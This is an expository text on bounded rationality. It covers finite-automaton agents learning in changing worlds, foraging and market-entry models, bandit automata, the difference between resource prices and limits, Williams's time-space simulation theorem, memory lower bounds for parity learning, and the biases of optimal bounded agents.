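Wilson's agent gathers evidence about a fact that never changes and acts on it once. An investor deciding each week whether to stay in the market, or a commuter choosing a route each morning, acts repeatedly, and old evidence may no longer apply. In *I'm Doing as Well as I Can*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2012) designed a finite automaton for such problems.

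### The model

The world is either good or bad, and in each round it switches with a small probability π. Because π is the same in both directions, the world is good half the time in the long run. In each round the agent chooses a safe action or a risky one. The safe action has a payoff of 0 and gives no signal. The risky action has a positive payoff *x*_G if the world is good and a negative payoff *x*_B if it is bad. The agent doesn't see this payoff but receives a signal that is more likely in one state than in the other. It wants the highest average payoff per round over an unlimited run.

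While an agent plays safe, it can't find out whether the world has turned good, so it has to risk a loss now and then to check. An agent told the true state in every round would play risky in good rounds and safe in bad ones, earning *x*_G/2 on average, and no program can do better.

The automaton has *N* memory states, numbered from 0 to *N* − 1, and follows these rules:

- In state 0 it plays safe. After each round there it moves to state 1 with a fixed exploration probability, *p*_exp, and otherwise stays.
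- In every other state it plays risky.
- After a strong good signal it moves up one state with probability *r*_u, unless it is already at the top.
- After a strong bad signal it moves down one state with probability *r*_d.
- After any other signal it stays where it is.

The designer decides which signals count as strong. Here is a run with four memory states, where *r*_u and *r*_d are both 1 and the risky action yields +1 or −1. The world turns bad after round 7.

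| Round | World | Memory state | Action | Signal | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 0 | safe | none | 0 |
| 2 | good | 0 | safe | none | 0 |
| 3 | good | 1 | risky | strong good | +1 |
| 4 | good | 2 | risky | weak bad | +1 |
| 5 | good | 2 | risky | strong good | +1 |
| 6 | good | 3 | risky | strong good | +1 |
| 7 | good | 3 | risky | strong bad | +1 |
| 8 | bad | 2 | risky | weak good | −1 |
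| 9 | bad | 2 | risky | strong bad | −1 |
| 10 | bad | 1 | risky | strong bad | −1 |
| 11 | bad | 0 | safe | none | 0 |

The agent explores after round 2 and earns 2 in total, while an agent told the true state would have earned 7. The first agent lost 2 by waiting in state 0 while the world was good and 3 by reacting slowly when the world turned bad. A longer line of states protects better against a misleading signal like the one in round 7, but makes the agent slower to stop after a real change.

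### How well a small automaton does

Halpern and colleagues simulated the automaton with π = 0.001, so the world switched about once every thousand rounds. The payoffs were again +1 and −1, and there were four signals, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the good state and in the reverse order in the bad state. The automaton moved up after the first signal, moved down after the fourth and ignored the other two. With the best exploration probability for its size, it earned more than 0.15 per round with two memory states and more than 0.4 with five. The maximum is 0.5, and an agent that always plays safe, always plays risky or chooses at random earns 0.

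With two states, the best exploration probability is about 0.2. In a good world the agent leaves state 1 with probability 0.1 per round and returns with probability 0.2, so it plays risky two thirds of the time. In a bad world it leaves with probability 0.4 and still returns with probability 0.2, so it plays risky one third of the time. Its average payoff is therefore ½ × 2/3 − ½ × 1/3, or about 0.17. The same kind of calculation gives about 0.30 for three states and 0.41 for five.

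How often the agent explores strongly affects its earnings. With five states, the best exploration probability is about 0.03. If the agent leaves state 0 with probability 0.001, it misses most of the good periods and earns about 0.14. If it leaves state 0 after every round, it keeps taking losses in bad periods and earns about 0.11. The exact probability matters less, and Halpern and colleagues found that the best value for five states also works well for larger automata.

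### What the theorem requires

Halpern and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of strong signals and of *r*_u and *r*_d, the automaton's average payoff approaches *x*_G/2 as the number of memory states grows. The theorem has two limit conditions:

$$N\pi\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\pi}{p_{\text{exp}}}\to 0$$

The first concerns the time the agent takes to move along the line. With the signals from the simulation, an agent in the top state moves down an average of 0.3 states per round once the world turns bad, so it needs about *N*/0.3 rounds to reach state 0. The world stays bad for 1/π rounds on average. If *N*π goes to zero, the descent takes up a negligible part of the bad period.

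The second condition requires the agent's average wait before exploring, 1/*p*_exp rounds, to be short compared with the 1/π rounds for which the world stays good.

These conditions are not quite sufficient, because they allow an exploration probability of 1. The agent would then play risky in at least every second bad round, however many memory states it had. Exploration therefore has to become rare as *N* grows, but not too quickly. Even in a good world, the agent sometimes falls to state 0 after a run of misleading signals, and if it explored too rarely, it would stay there for most of the good period.

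One choice that works is π = 1/*N*² and *p*_exp = 1/*N*. With the payoffs and signals from the simulation, the agent then earns roughly 0.5 − 4/*N* for large *N*, which is 0.46 with 100 memory states and 0.496 with 1,000.

The world changes more and more rarely in this limit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a payoff near the ceiling at any fixed rate of change. Even a Bayesian with unlimited memory falls short of the ceiling at a fixed rate, because it needs a few signals to notice a switch. The theorem also doesn't show that this automaton is the best one with *N* memory states. Wilson had characterized the best automaton for a fixed world, but Halpern and colleagues could not do so for a changing one.

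### When end states should be hard to leave

The best automaton for a fixed world almost never leaves its end states, so in a changing world it keeps acting on an old conclusion. If it left the top state in response to only one in a hundred strong bad signals, it would take 250 rounds on average to make its first move down after the simulated world turned bad. That is a quarter of a typical bad period, and the agent loses 1 in every round. Halpern and colleagues conclude that making the end states hard to leave is clearly not optimal.

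Results by Daniel Monte and Maher Said suggest that this depends on how often the world changes. In their model, the agent tries to match its action to a state of the world, H or L, that switches with probability π. The agent receives a high or low signal with accuracy ρ in every round, whatever it does, so it never needs to explore. They consider only automata that treat H and L symmetrically.

Monte and Said (2010), in *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, found that the best automaton with two memory states uses no randomness, however rarely the world changes, and chooses the action that matches the last signal. If each signal is correct with probability ρ = 0.6 and the world changes with probability π = 0.01 each period, this agent is right about 60 percent of the time. If it switched with probability 0.1 after a contrary signal, it would be right 58 percent of the time,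 and with probability 0.01, 53 percent.

Their two signals are equally strong, so this contrasts less sharply than they claim with the fixed world, where randomness can be very valuable. With such signals and two memory states, an agent in a fixed world is right with probability ρ in the long run whether it switches after every contrary signal or only rarely. Slow switching gains it nothing there, and also causes delay once the world can change.

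With three memory states, slow switching can help. Monte and Said (2013), in *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, show that if the world changes rarely enough, the agent should leave an end state after a contrary signal with probability

$$x=\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{(1-2\pi)\,\rho(1-\rho)}}$$

For ρ = 0.6 and π = 0.001, the best exit probability is about 0.09. An agent that uses it is right 68 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for one that always leaves. With an exit probability of 0.001, the agent is right 54 percent of the time, even though that value would be nearly ideal in a fixed world. As π goes to zero, the best exit probability does too, so the three-state automaton approaches Wilson's.

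More frequent change makes both randomness and memory less useful. For ρ = 0.6, the results are:

| Chance of a switch per round | Best use of three memory states |
|---|---|
| below 0.097 | leave the end states only some of the time |
| 0.097 to 0.162 | move one state after every signal |
| 0.162 and above | jump between the end states and never use the middle one |

Once π reaches ρ(1 − ρ), which is 0.24 here, an agent with two memory states does as well as a Bayesian with unlimited memory. If π is 0.3, the Bayesian's odds for H before the next signal never exceed about 1.3, even after an unbroken run of high signals. A single low signal divides those odds by 1.5 and makes L more likely, so the Bayesian also follows the last signal. More accurate signals lower the threshold. With ρ = 0.99, two memory states are enough if the world changes about once in a hundred rounds.

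The benefit of extra memory can also be uneven. When ρ is 0.6 and π is 0.17, three memory states do no better than two, but four do. A designer who added states one at a time until one failed to help would stop too early.

### An application to foraging

In *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, Halpern and Seeman (2016) tried a simplified version of the automaton on a model of an animal looking for food in winter. The biologists McNamara, Trimmer and Houston had built the model to explain why starlings prefer a food source that fed them when they were hungry, even if another source delivers food sooner. The animal has up to 10 units of energy, uses one per time step and dies if it runs out. The environment switches between good and sparse with probability 0.02 per step.

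At each step the animal finds 0, 1 or 2 units of food and uses one. On average, the risky option yields a net gain of 0.8 units in a good environment and a net loss of 0.2 in a sparse one. The safe option yields a net gain of 0.4 units in a good environment and 0.2 in a sparse one. Half the time only one of the two options is available, so the animal sometimes has to take the risky one, and it learns about the environment without deliberately exploring.

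The biologists' rule keeps a running value for each option and gives more weight to food found when reserves are low. Halpern and Seeman simulated 100,000 winters of 500 steps each for this rule and three others. In a second test, they made the safe option less rewarding, the risky option worse in a sparse environment, and both options available more often.

| Rule | Survival, original settings | Survival, second test |
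|---|---|---|
| Told the true state | about 91% | about 86% |
| Always safe when possible | almost 91% | about 70% |
| Automaton with two memory states | over 85% | about 74% |
| Running values | just under 80% | about 5% |

The running values fail for much the same reason as end states that are hard to leave. The environment changes every 50 steps on average, but each new result counts for only 2 percent of an option's value, so the animal must try an option about 34 times before old results lose half their weight. After a long good period, the animal keeps choosing the risky option well into the sparse period that follows. Automata with more than two memory states are also slower to change, and in the original settings the extra states did not help.

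The original settings are a poor test of memory, because an animal that always chooses the safe option and remembers nothing does almost as well as one told the true state. The second test shows more clearly that remembering one recent result can be useful. Both tests assume that the animal already knows which option is safe. The running-value rule doesn't require this knowledge, which may be an advantage in an unfamiliar environment.

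### The market-entry contest

Halpern and colleagues also compared their automaton with human behavior, using a prediction contest organized by the economists and psychologists Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth. *A Choice Prediction Competition for Market Entry Games* (Erev, Ert and Roth, 2010) describes the first of the contest's two experiments, in which 120 students played in groups of four. In each trial, every player either entered a risky market or stayed out. The more players entered, the less each entrant earned.

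The payoff for entering was 10 − *kE* plus the result of a gamble, where *E* was the number of entrants and *k* varied between games. In one game *k* was 4, and the gamble paid 20 with probability 0.31 and −9 otherwise. Each entrant received 22 or −7 if two players entered, and 18 or −11 if three did. In this game, a player who did not enter gained or lost 5 or 2 points, depending on the gamble and a coin toss. The players did not know these rules, but after each trial they saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have paid.

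Participants played 40 games of 50 trials each. They repeated their previous choice in 75 percent of trials, and in the second half of each game they chose the option that had just done better 67 percent of the time. They switched most often in games where the gamble's two outcomes were about equally likely, which fits the idea that surprising results prompt people to switch. The organizers published these data and challenged other researchers to predict entry rates, average payoffs and how often players would switch in 40 new games.

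The winning model was BI-SAW, short for "bounded memory, inertia, sampling and weighting". Chen, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games*, describe a simulated player that responds in one of three ways in each trial:

- **Exploration:** with a small fixed probability, it chooses at random.
- **Inertia:** otherwise, it may repeat its last choice, and is less likely to do so if the last result was surprising.
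- **Exploitation:** if it does neither, it chooses the option with the higher estimated value. The estimate combines the average of all past payoffs with the average of a small sample from the last six trials.

The six-trial limit was the only change from I-SAW, the best of the organizers' baseline models. The limit reduced the prediction error on the new games from 1.17 to 1.02, averaged over the three quantities in each half of a game. Chen and colleagues then drew 100 random samples from the new games, and BI-SAW did at least as well as I-SAW on every sample. Another team also built its three entries on I-SAW, according to *Market Entry Prediction Competition 2010*.

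Halpern and colleagues argue that their automaton implements the same three responses. It explores when it leaves state 0. It shows inertia when it ignores weak signals or, if *r*_u or *r*_d is below 1, some strong ones. It exploits what it has learned by choosing the action assigned to its current state, which roughly summarizes the last few strong signals.

The resemblance is only qualitative. BI-SAW includes the average of all past payoffs, which no finite automaton can track exactly over an unlimited run. It can also explore from either option, whereas the automaton explores only from the safe one. In the contest, unlike in the model, players could learn about the market while staying out, the safer option had a variable payoff, and the gamble was drawn afresh in each trial, so there was no lasting good or bad state to discover. Changes in the other players' behavior were the nearest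 equivalent.

### Automata that play slot machines

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, called arms, with unknown chances of paying out. In *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, Liu and Halpern (2020) study the case where each arm pays either 1 or 0 and its chance of paying never changes. They prove that, apart from special cases such as an arm that always pays, no finite automaton can guarantee an average payoff that approaches the best arm's. An automaton that can settle permanently on one arm might settle on an inferior one. If it never settles, then from each of its memory states it has some chance of soon playing an inferior arm. Because there are finitely many states, the smallest of these chances is above zero, so the average loss doesn't shrink to zero.

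The loss can still be small. Liu and Halpern's automaton uses an aspiration level, as in Simon's satisficing. It starts with a high level and tests one arm at a time against an imaginary arm that pays at that level. It draws the imaginary arm's results at random and uses a counter to track which arm is ahead. If the real arm gets 20 ahead, the automaton plays it from then on. If the real arm falls 3 behind, the automaton tries the next one. If every arm fails, it lowers the aspiration level and starts again.

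The unequal limits make the automaton quick to reject an arm and slow to accept one. At an aspiration level of 0.695, it has less than one chance in ten million of accepting an arm that pays half the time in a single test. It accepts an arm that pays 75 percent of the time only 56 percent of the time, but it tests a rejected arm again at a lower aspiration level. Accepting a poor arm would be a much worse mistake than rejecting a good one, because the automaton could never correct it.

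With 50 arms and 100 aspiration levels, the automaton needs 50 × 100 × 23 = 115,000 memory states, which fit in 17 bits. An earlier automaton by Ariel Rao keeps a separate rank for each of two arms. With 100 ranks, extending that design to 50 arms would take at least 100⁵⁰ memory states. Liu and Halpern compared their automaton with three other methods in simulations with 50 arms:

| Method | Memory needed | Shortfall from the best arm after 50,000 plays |
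|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with its current probability of being best | unlimited | 0.003 |
| Knockout tournament between arms | just over 100,000 states | 0.007 |
| Aspiration level | 115,000 states | 0.008 |
| Usually play the best arm so far, sometimes a random one | unlimited | 0.025 |

The tournament does slightly better than the aspiration level and uses fewer memory states, but it keeps alternating between two arms, which is a drawback if switching takes effort.

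Both finite automata eventually settle on one arm permanently, which would be a serious weakness if the arms could change. Liu and Halpern suggest restarting the tests from time to time. An automaton could do this without a clock by restarting with a small probability after each play, though it would sometimes abandon a good arm.

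## How a price differs from a limit, and time from memory

Halpern and colleagues describe charging for resources and limiting them as closely related approaches. They say that a theorist who wants an agent to choose an automaton with *N* memory states can simply charge appropriately for states. This is right if the charge can take any form. But if it has to be a constant price per state or per second, there can be programs that an agent would choose under a limit but not under any such price.

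### A charge that reproduces a limit

A complexity function can reproduce a limit of *N* memory states by subtracting nothing from the agent's utility for an automaton with up to *N* states and *K* for a larger one. The agent stays within *N* if *K* exceeds the most that extra memory could be worth. In Wilson's problem, with ρ = 0.6 and a very long run of signals, the best automaton with five memory states is right 83.5 percent of the time. More memory cannot raise accuracy above 100 percent, so a *K* of 0.165 reproduces a limit of five. The theorist has to know the limit already, because the complexity function includes it.

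It is harder to set a penalty that has the same effect as a limit when the amount of computation varies with the input. In the primality problem, a strict limit would exclude every program that might run past 2²⁰ steps. The penalty of 10 is weaker, because the program that overran on one input in five was still better than passing. To make passing better than any program that overruns on even one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely inputs, the penalty would have to be about ten trillion. A real deadline is usually more like the small penalty, since a late answer to one question does not spoil the answers to others.

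### Why a constant price is different

Suppose an agent can run one of three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. It can also do nothing, for a utility of 0. Each procedure yields exactly 0.1 per second. The table gives the quality of each procedure minus the price of its running time:

| Price per second | 2-second procedure | 5-second procedure | 7-second procedure | Best choice |
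|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 7-second procedure |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tie with doing nothing |
| 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.35 | nothing |

At any price below 0.1 the agent runs the 7-second procedure, and at any price above 0.1 it runs none. With a 5-second deadline and no price, it runs the 5-second procedure. A constant price can give that result only if it is exactly 0.1 and the agent happens to break the tie that way.

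The reverse problem does not arise. Let *q*(*M*) be the quality of program *M* and *t*(*M*) its running time, and suppose *M* is the best choice at a price of *c* per second. Then for any other program *M*′ that takes no longer than *M*,

$$q(M')\;\le\;q(M)-c\,\big[t(M)-t(M')\big]\;\le\;q(M)$$

so *M* is also a best choice under a deadline of *t*(*M*). Every choice that a price produces is therefore one that some limit would produce, but some limits produce choices that no price does.

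A graph shows which programs can be best at some price. Each program is a point, with running time on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis, and doing nothing is the origin. A string stretched over the top of the points, from the origin to the highest one, traces their upper convex hull. Programs with the same net score at price *c* lie on a straight line of slope *c*, and the best program is on the highest such line that touches a point. A program below the hull can never be best, because a line lowered from above always touches the hull first. A program on a straight stretch of the hull can tie for best, but only a program at a corner can win outright.

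In the example, all the points lie on one straight line. If the 5-second procedure had a quality of 0.55, it would be at a corner, and any price between 0.075 and 0.11 would select it. If its quality were 0.45, it would lie below the line through the other points, and no price would make it tie for best. A 5-second deadline would select it in both cases.

A price and a limit can lead to the same choice when each extra unit of the resource adds less than the one before, because every program is then the best choice at some price. This is true of Wilson's problem. With ρ = 0.6, the fifth memory state raises the long-run probability of being right by 0.064 and the sixth by 0.049, so an agent charged a constant 0.055 per state chooses five. In the safe example, however, each digit of the combination is worth twice as much as the one before. The agent buys all 20 digits at any constant price below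 about $50,000 per digit, and none at any higher price. An agent limited to ten free digits would take all ten, though they would raise the value of its attempt only to about $977.

### Randomising and average budgets

The gap narrows if the limit applies only to average time. Suppose the 5-second procedure has a quality of 0.45 and the agent may use 5 seconds on average. It can run the 7-second procedure with probability 0.6 and the 2-second one with probability 0.4. Its average time is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5 seconds and its average quality is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, so it has no reason to use the 5-second procedure. Randomising lets the agent reach any point on the string, so the programs below the string are no longer worth running.

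For every average budget, there is then a price at which the best mixture is among the agent's best choices. Here that price is 0.1. At that price, the agent is indifferent between the 2-second procedure, the 7-second procedure, doing nothing, and every combination of them, so the budget is still needed to determine the proportions.

An agent with many similar tasks doesn't need to randomise. If it has 500 seconds for 100 letters, it can run the 7-second procedure on 60 of them and the 2-second one on the other 40. But if each letter has its own 5-second deadline, the 7-second procedure never finishes in time, so randomising doesn't help. Nor does it help under a constant price, because the net score of a mixture is an average of the net scores of its procedures.

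### When to use each model

A price fits a resource that has other uses. Someone who rents a processor by the second pays less if the program stops early. Even on a machine with a fixed amount of time, a second spent on one task is unavailable for another, so each task in effect faces a price. Suppose an agent has 9 seconds for two tasks, one three times as important as the other. For each, it can run a quick, medium or slow procedure, which takes 1, 3 or 6 seconds and gives a result of quality 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8. At a price of 0.05 per second, the medium procedure is best for the ordinary task and the slow one for the important task. Together they take exactly 9 seconds, and no other way of dividing the time does better. Once the agent knows the price, it can choose a procedure for each task separately, though someone has to find the right price first.

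A limit is the right model for a resource whose amount is fixed and whose unused part is worthless. Liu and Halpern's slot-machine automaton has 115,000 memory states, which take 17 bits to store. Those bits could represent 131,072 states, and leaving the other 16,072 unused saves nothing. The right model can change, since memory has a price while the designer is deciding which chip to buy, but the chip sets a limit once it is bought.

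Mistakes also have different effects in the two models. An agent that believes the price is 0.101 when it is really 0.099 does nothing instead of running the 7-second procedure, but it loses only 0.007 in utility. If a designer sets a deadline of 4.9 seconds when 5 were available, the agent has to use the 2-second procedure and loses 0.3.

For researchers who model behaviour, Halpern and colleagues also suggest charging for resources when the main interest is the complexity function, which experiments could presumably test, and limiting resources when the main interest is the details of the algorithm.

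### Buying time with memory

The choice between a price and a limit arises for any resource, but time and memory are not interchangeable, since a program can reuse memory but cannot recover time. Russell and Subramanian note that Neyman limits the memory but not the speed of players in repeated games, while their own mail sorter is short of time.

A program can often save time by storing results. Suppose an agent has to say whether numbers below 2²⁰ are prime, and it receives 1,022,117, which is 1,009 × 1,013. It can divide the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. If it has stored a list of small primes, it can divide by only those, and if it has stored every answer, it doesn't need to divide at all.

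| Stored in advance | Memory for stored results | Work for 1,022,117 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 1,008 divisions |
| the 172 primes below 1,024 | 215 bytes | 169 divisions |
| one bit for each number below 2²⁰ | 128 kilobytes | one lookup |

Filling the table takes time as well, so it is worthwhile only if the agent expects many questions.

A program can also save memory by discarding results and computing them again. Suppose an agent has played a game of 10,000 moves and wants to inspect the positions in reverse order. If it stores every position, it needs room for 10,000. If it stores only the opening position and replays the game each time, it has to make about 50 million moves. If it stores every hundredth position and replays one block of 100 moves at a time, it needs room for about 200 positions and makes about 20,000 moves. That is a fiftieth of the memory and twice the work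 of storing every position.

### Williams's theorem

The compromise works because the agent can restart the game from any stored position. In many other computations, a late step may depend on several much earlier results. For fifty years, the best general method for such computations saved little memory. A program that takes *t* steps uses at most about *t* memory cells, since it can reach only a few new ones at each step. In 1975 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant showed how to reduce this to about *t*/log *t*. According to Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025), Paul and two other researchers then proved that no general method could do better if two pieces of data can never occupy the same memory at once.

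Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, avoided that assumption and proved that

$$\text{TIME}[t]\subseteq\text{SPACE}\big[\sqrt{t\log t}\,\big]$$

TIME[*t*] is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine with several tapes can solve in about *t* steps, and SPACE[*s*] is the set it can solve with about *s* memory cells. If we ignore constant factors, a computation of a trillion steps needs about 25 billion cells under the 1975 method and about 6.3 million under Williams's.

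The proof divides the computation into blocks of *b* steps. A tape head moves at most one cell per step, so within a block it can reach only a short stretch of tape. The result of a block therefore takes about *b* cells to write down and depends on only a few earlier blocks. Williams arranges these dependencies as a tree with the last block at the root. Below each block are the earlier blocks it depends on, so the same block can appear in several places. The tree has about *t*/*b* levels. Evaluating it one branch at a time would mean storing about *b* cells at each level, or *t* in all, which saves nothing.

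Williams instead uses an algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz that performs calculations in memory that is already full. A single multiplication shows the idea. Suppose two registers hold 7 and 5, which the program must not lose, and it has to add 3 × 4 to a third register. It can compute the 3 and the 4 whenever it likes but has no free space to store them. It proceeds as follows:

1. It adds 7 × 5 = 35 to the third register.
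2. It adds 3 to the first register, making 10, and subtracts 10 × 5 = 50 from the third.
3. It adds 4 to the second register, making 9, and adds 10 × 9 = 90 to the third.
4. It subtracts 3 from the first register, restoring the 7, and subtracts 7 × 9 = 63 from the third.
5. It subtracts 4 from the second register, restoring the 5.

The third register has gained 35 − 50 + 90 − 63 = 12, and the other two are unchanged. Cook and Mertz use a more general version of this method, so all levels of the tree can share the same *b* cells. Each level needs only about log *b* more bits to track the calculation. The total is about *b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b* cells, and choosing *b* close to √(*t* log *t*) gives Williams's bound.

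Saving this memory takes much more time. The program in the example had to compute both the 3 and the 4 twice, once to add the number and once to subtract it. If every level of a tree required this, the program would compute each value twenty levels down about a million times. Williams's simulation also has to try different guesses about where the tape heads move, because the dependencies between blocks aren't known in advance. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives the simulation's running time as 2 to a power proportional to √(*t* log *t*). Ignoring constants again, simulating a computation of 1,000 steps would need only about 100 cells but would take about 10³⁰ steps. Williams leaves open whether saving less memory would allow a faster simulation.

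Later work makes the tree evaluation faster by storing more. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026) groups several levels of the tree together and keeps the inputs to each group, so that the program recomputes them far less often. For a tree whose description has length *n*, Cook and Mertz's algorithm takes about *n* to the power log log *n* steps, an exponent that grows with *n*. Asadi and Cleve's algorithm takes about *n* to the power 1/ε plus a constant, and uses slightly more than (log *n*)^(1+ε) bits. The designer can choose any positive ε, and a larger ε uses more memory and less time. This does not make Williams's simulation practical, because the tree it evaluates is exponentially large.

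The theorem applies to Turing machines with several tapes and to machines whose memory accesses are easy to predict, but not to general random-access machines, which can jump to any memory cell at any step and are closer to real computers. Henzinger and colleagues describe a manuscript that OpenAI released in September 2026, which reports a simulation of one-tape machines in about *t*^(2/5) cells. They point out that this would imply a simulation of random-access machines in about *t*^(4/5).

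Williams's theorem implies that some problems solvable with *s* memory cells take nearly *s*² steps or more on a Turing machine with several tapes. Suppose instead that a program could solve every such problem in *s*^1.9 steps. By the theorem, another program could then solve them all with roughly *s*^0.95 cells. But theorists have known since the 1960s that *s* cells can solve some problems that so much smaller a memory cannot. For an agent under the limiting approach with practically unlimited time, a limit on memory alone excludes much less than it might seem to, but an agent that also has a deadline gains nothing from the simulation.

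### When the evidence arrives only once

Williams's method can discard results because it can always recompute them from the input, which stays available. But an agent that receives signals from the world often gets each one only once. If it has not stored the information it needs, extra computing time cannot recover that information.

Ran Raz showed how serious this can be in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016). The agent has to learn a hidden string of *n* bits. Each example consists of a random string of *n* bits and the parity of the hidden bits at the positions where the random string has a 1. The parity is 0 if an even number of those hidden bits are 1, and 1 otherwise. If the hidden string is 101, the random string 110 picks out its first two bits, 1 and 0, so the parity is 1. The strings 011 and 111 have parities 1 and 0. Only 101 fits all three examples, so they are enough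 to identify it.

The agent can learn the string in two obvious ways. It can treat each example as an equation and solve the equations by eliminating unknowns. For *n* = 100 this takes a little over 100 examples, but the agent has to store about 100 equations of 101 bits each, or 10,100 bits. Or it can hold one guess in memory, test it on new examples, and move to the next guess as soon as it fails. This needs little more than 100 bits. Ruling out a wrong guess takes two examples on average, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ strings to try, so the agent should expect to use about 10³⁰ examples.

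Raz proved that any algorithm for the problem needs either at least *n*²/25 bits of memory or a number of examples that grows exponentially with *n*. Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Stefan Wager had conjectured a result of this kind. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) adds that Raz's bound holds even if the agent only has to learn the parity function approximately. *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (2017) describes similar bounds for a large class of other learning problems.

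The hidden string takes only *n* bits to store, so finding an answer can require far more memory than storing it. Wilson's agent, by contrast, could reach 99 percent accuracy with 13 memory states, or less than four bits, because it has only two possibilities to distinguish and every signal is direct evidence about which one is true. In parity learning, a single example gives no information about any one bit of the hidden string unless the random string contains exactly one 1. The agent has to combine many examples, so it has to store them in some form.

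The bound is weaker if the agent can go through the same examples more than once. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) reports that with two passes, an agent whose memory grows more slowly than *n*^1.5 still needs a number of examples exponential in √*n*. With about *n*^(log *n*) passes, a number that grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but much more slowly than 2ⁿ, memory proportional to *n* is enough. An agent that has a recording of the examples, and time to reread it often enough, can therefore manage with less working memory.

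In parity learning, too, a price on memory and a limit on it have very different effects. For *n* = 100, solving the equations uses about 10,000 more bits than guessing and saves about 10³⁰ examples. At constant prices, guessing is better only if one bit of memory costs more than about 10²⁶ examples, so an agent that can buy memory will in practice always buy it. If *n* is large and the agent's memory is limited to less than *n*²/25 bits, the agent cannot learn the string from any realistic number of examples, however cheap they are.

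## Biases that optimal bounded agents should show

Psychologists have found that people depart from Bayes' rule in regular ways. For example, they hold on to first impressions, and two people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Halpern and Pass, and separately Wilson, argue that an agent could show several of these biases while running the best program available to it. In Halpern and Pass's model, reading evidence lowers the agent's utility, whereas Wilson's model limits the agent's memory. The two models predict some of the same biases, but under different conditions.

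### When to stop reading

Suppose H and L are equally likely and an agent has to name the true one. It can read signals with accuracy ρ = 0.7. It earns 1 for a right answer and loses 0.01 for each signal it reads. Halpern and Pass think of this loss as the effort of taking in information, such as reading a newspaper article.

The agent could decide in advance how many signals to read and then follow the majority, or it could read until one side leads by a set number:

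| Program | Chance of being right | Average signals read | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 5 signals | 0.837 | 5 | 0.787 |
| Read 11 signals | 0.922 | 11 | 0.812 |
| Read 13 signals | 0.938 | 13 | 0.808 |
| Stop at a lead of 2 | 0.845 | 3.4 | 0.810 |
| Stop at a lead of 3 | 0.927 | 6.4 | 0.863 |
| Stop at a lead of 4 | 0.967 | 9.3 | 0.874 |
| Stop at a lead of 5 | 0.986 | 12.1 | 0.864 |

The best fixed number of signals is 11, because two more would raise the chance of being right by only 0.016, less than the 0.02 penalty for reading them. Stopping at a lead of 4 does better because the agent reads few signals when they agree and more when they are mixed.

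The averages for the stopping programs come from Wald's identity, which *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026) uses for the same kind of comparison. The average lead at stopping equals the average change per signal times the average number of signals. Here each signal moves the lead toward the truth by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The agent stops 4 ahead on the true side 96.7 percent of the time and 4 behind otherwise, so its average lead at stopping is 3.74 and it reads an average of 3.74/0.4 = 9.3 signals. The paper also shows that which evidence is better can depend on the kind of program. In its example, a crowd of labelers produces fewer errors than a pool of experts if the agent reads exactly twenty labels, but the experts produce fewer errors, 0.0005 percent against 0.0017 percent, if the agent stops at a set lead and reads twenty labels on average.

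Halpern and Pass derive the first-impressions bias from a fixed sample size. At some point another signal is not worth reading, so the agent ignores all later ones. With a fixed sample of 11, the order of the first 11 signals makes no difference, but with the stopping rule, order matters much sooner. Suppose twelve signals are available, four high and eight low. The agent reads only the first four, answering H if the high signals come first and L if the low ones do. A Bayesian who read all twelve would give L a probability of 0.967 in either order.

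The agent judged everything it read correctly. After four high signals, the probability of H is 0.967, and reading more would not be worth it. Only someone who knows about the other eight signals can see the bias.

### How the same evidence divides two agents

Now suppose earlier evidence has given Anna a lead of 2 for H and Ben a lead of 2 for L. Both can read the same twelve new signals, two high followed by ten low. Anna reads the two high signals, reaches a lead of 4 and answers H. Those two signals bring Ben's lead to zero, so he keeps reading and answers L after four low signals. Anna's probability of H has risen from 0.845 to 0.967, and Ben's has fallen from 0.155 to 0.033. If they had read all twelve signals, both would have answered L, and Anna would have been 99.4 percent sure of it.

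I chose this sequence to make Anna and Ben disagree, but such disagreement is fairly common. If they read from the same endless stream of signals, they stop at opposite conclusions about 18 percent of the time.

The disagreement arises because Anna reads two signals and Ben reads six. In Wilson's model, two agents can take in exactly the same signals and still move apart, because an agent that reaches an end state almost never leaves it. Suppose there are four memory states and the signals are low, high, high. An agent that starts in state 2 drops to state 1 after the low signal and very probably ignores both high ones. An agent that starts in state 3 drops to state 2, then climbs to 3 and 4. With ρ = 0.7, the four states correspond to probabilities of H of 0.07, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.93, so both agents have become surer of what they already believed. Bayesians who started at 0.30 and 0.70 would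 have finished at 0.50 and 0.845. (Halpern and colleagues give a five-state version in which the two final decisions are the wrong way round. An agent stuck at the end of the line for one state of the world should name that state.)

Wilson also imagines two people reading reports on whether capital punishment deters crime. Each has five memory states. The opponent starts in state 2 and the supporter in state 4, and they read two reports on each side in a random order. In two of the six possible orders, both become more extreme. In the other four, one becomes more extreme and the other finishes where they started, so the balanced evidence widens the gap between them in every order.

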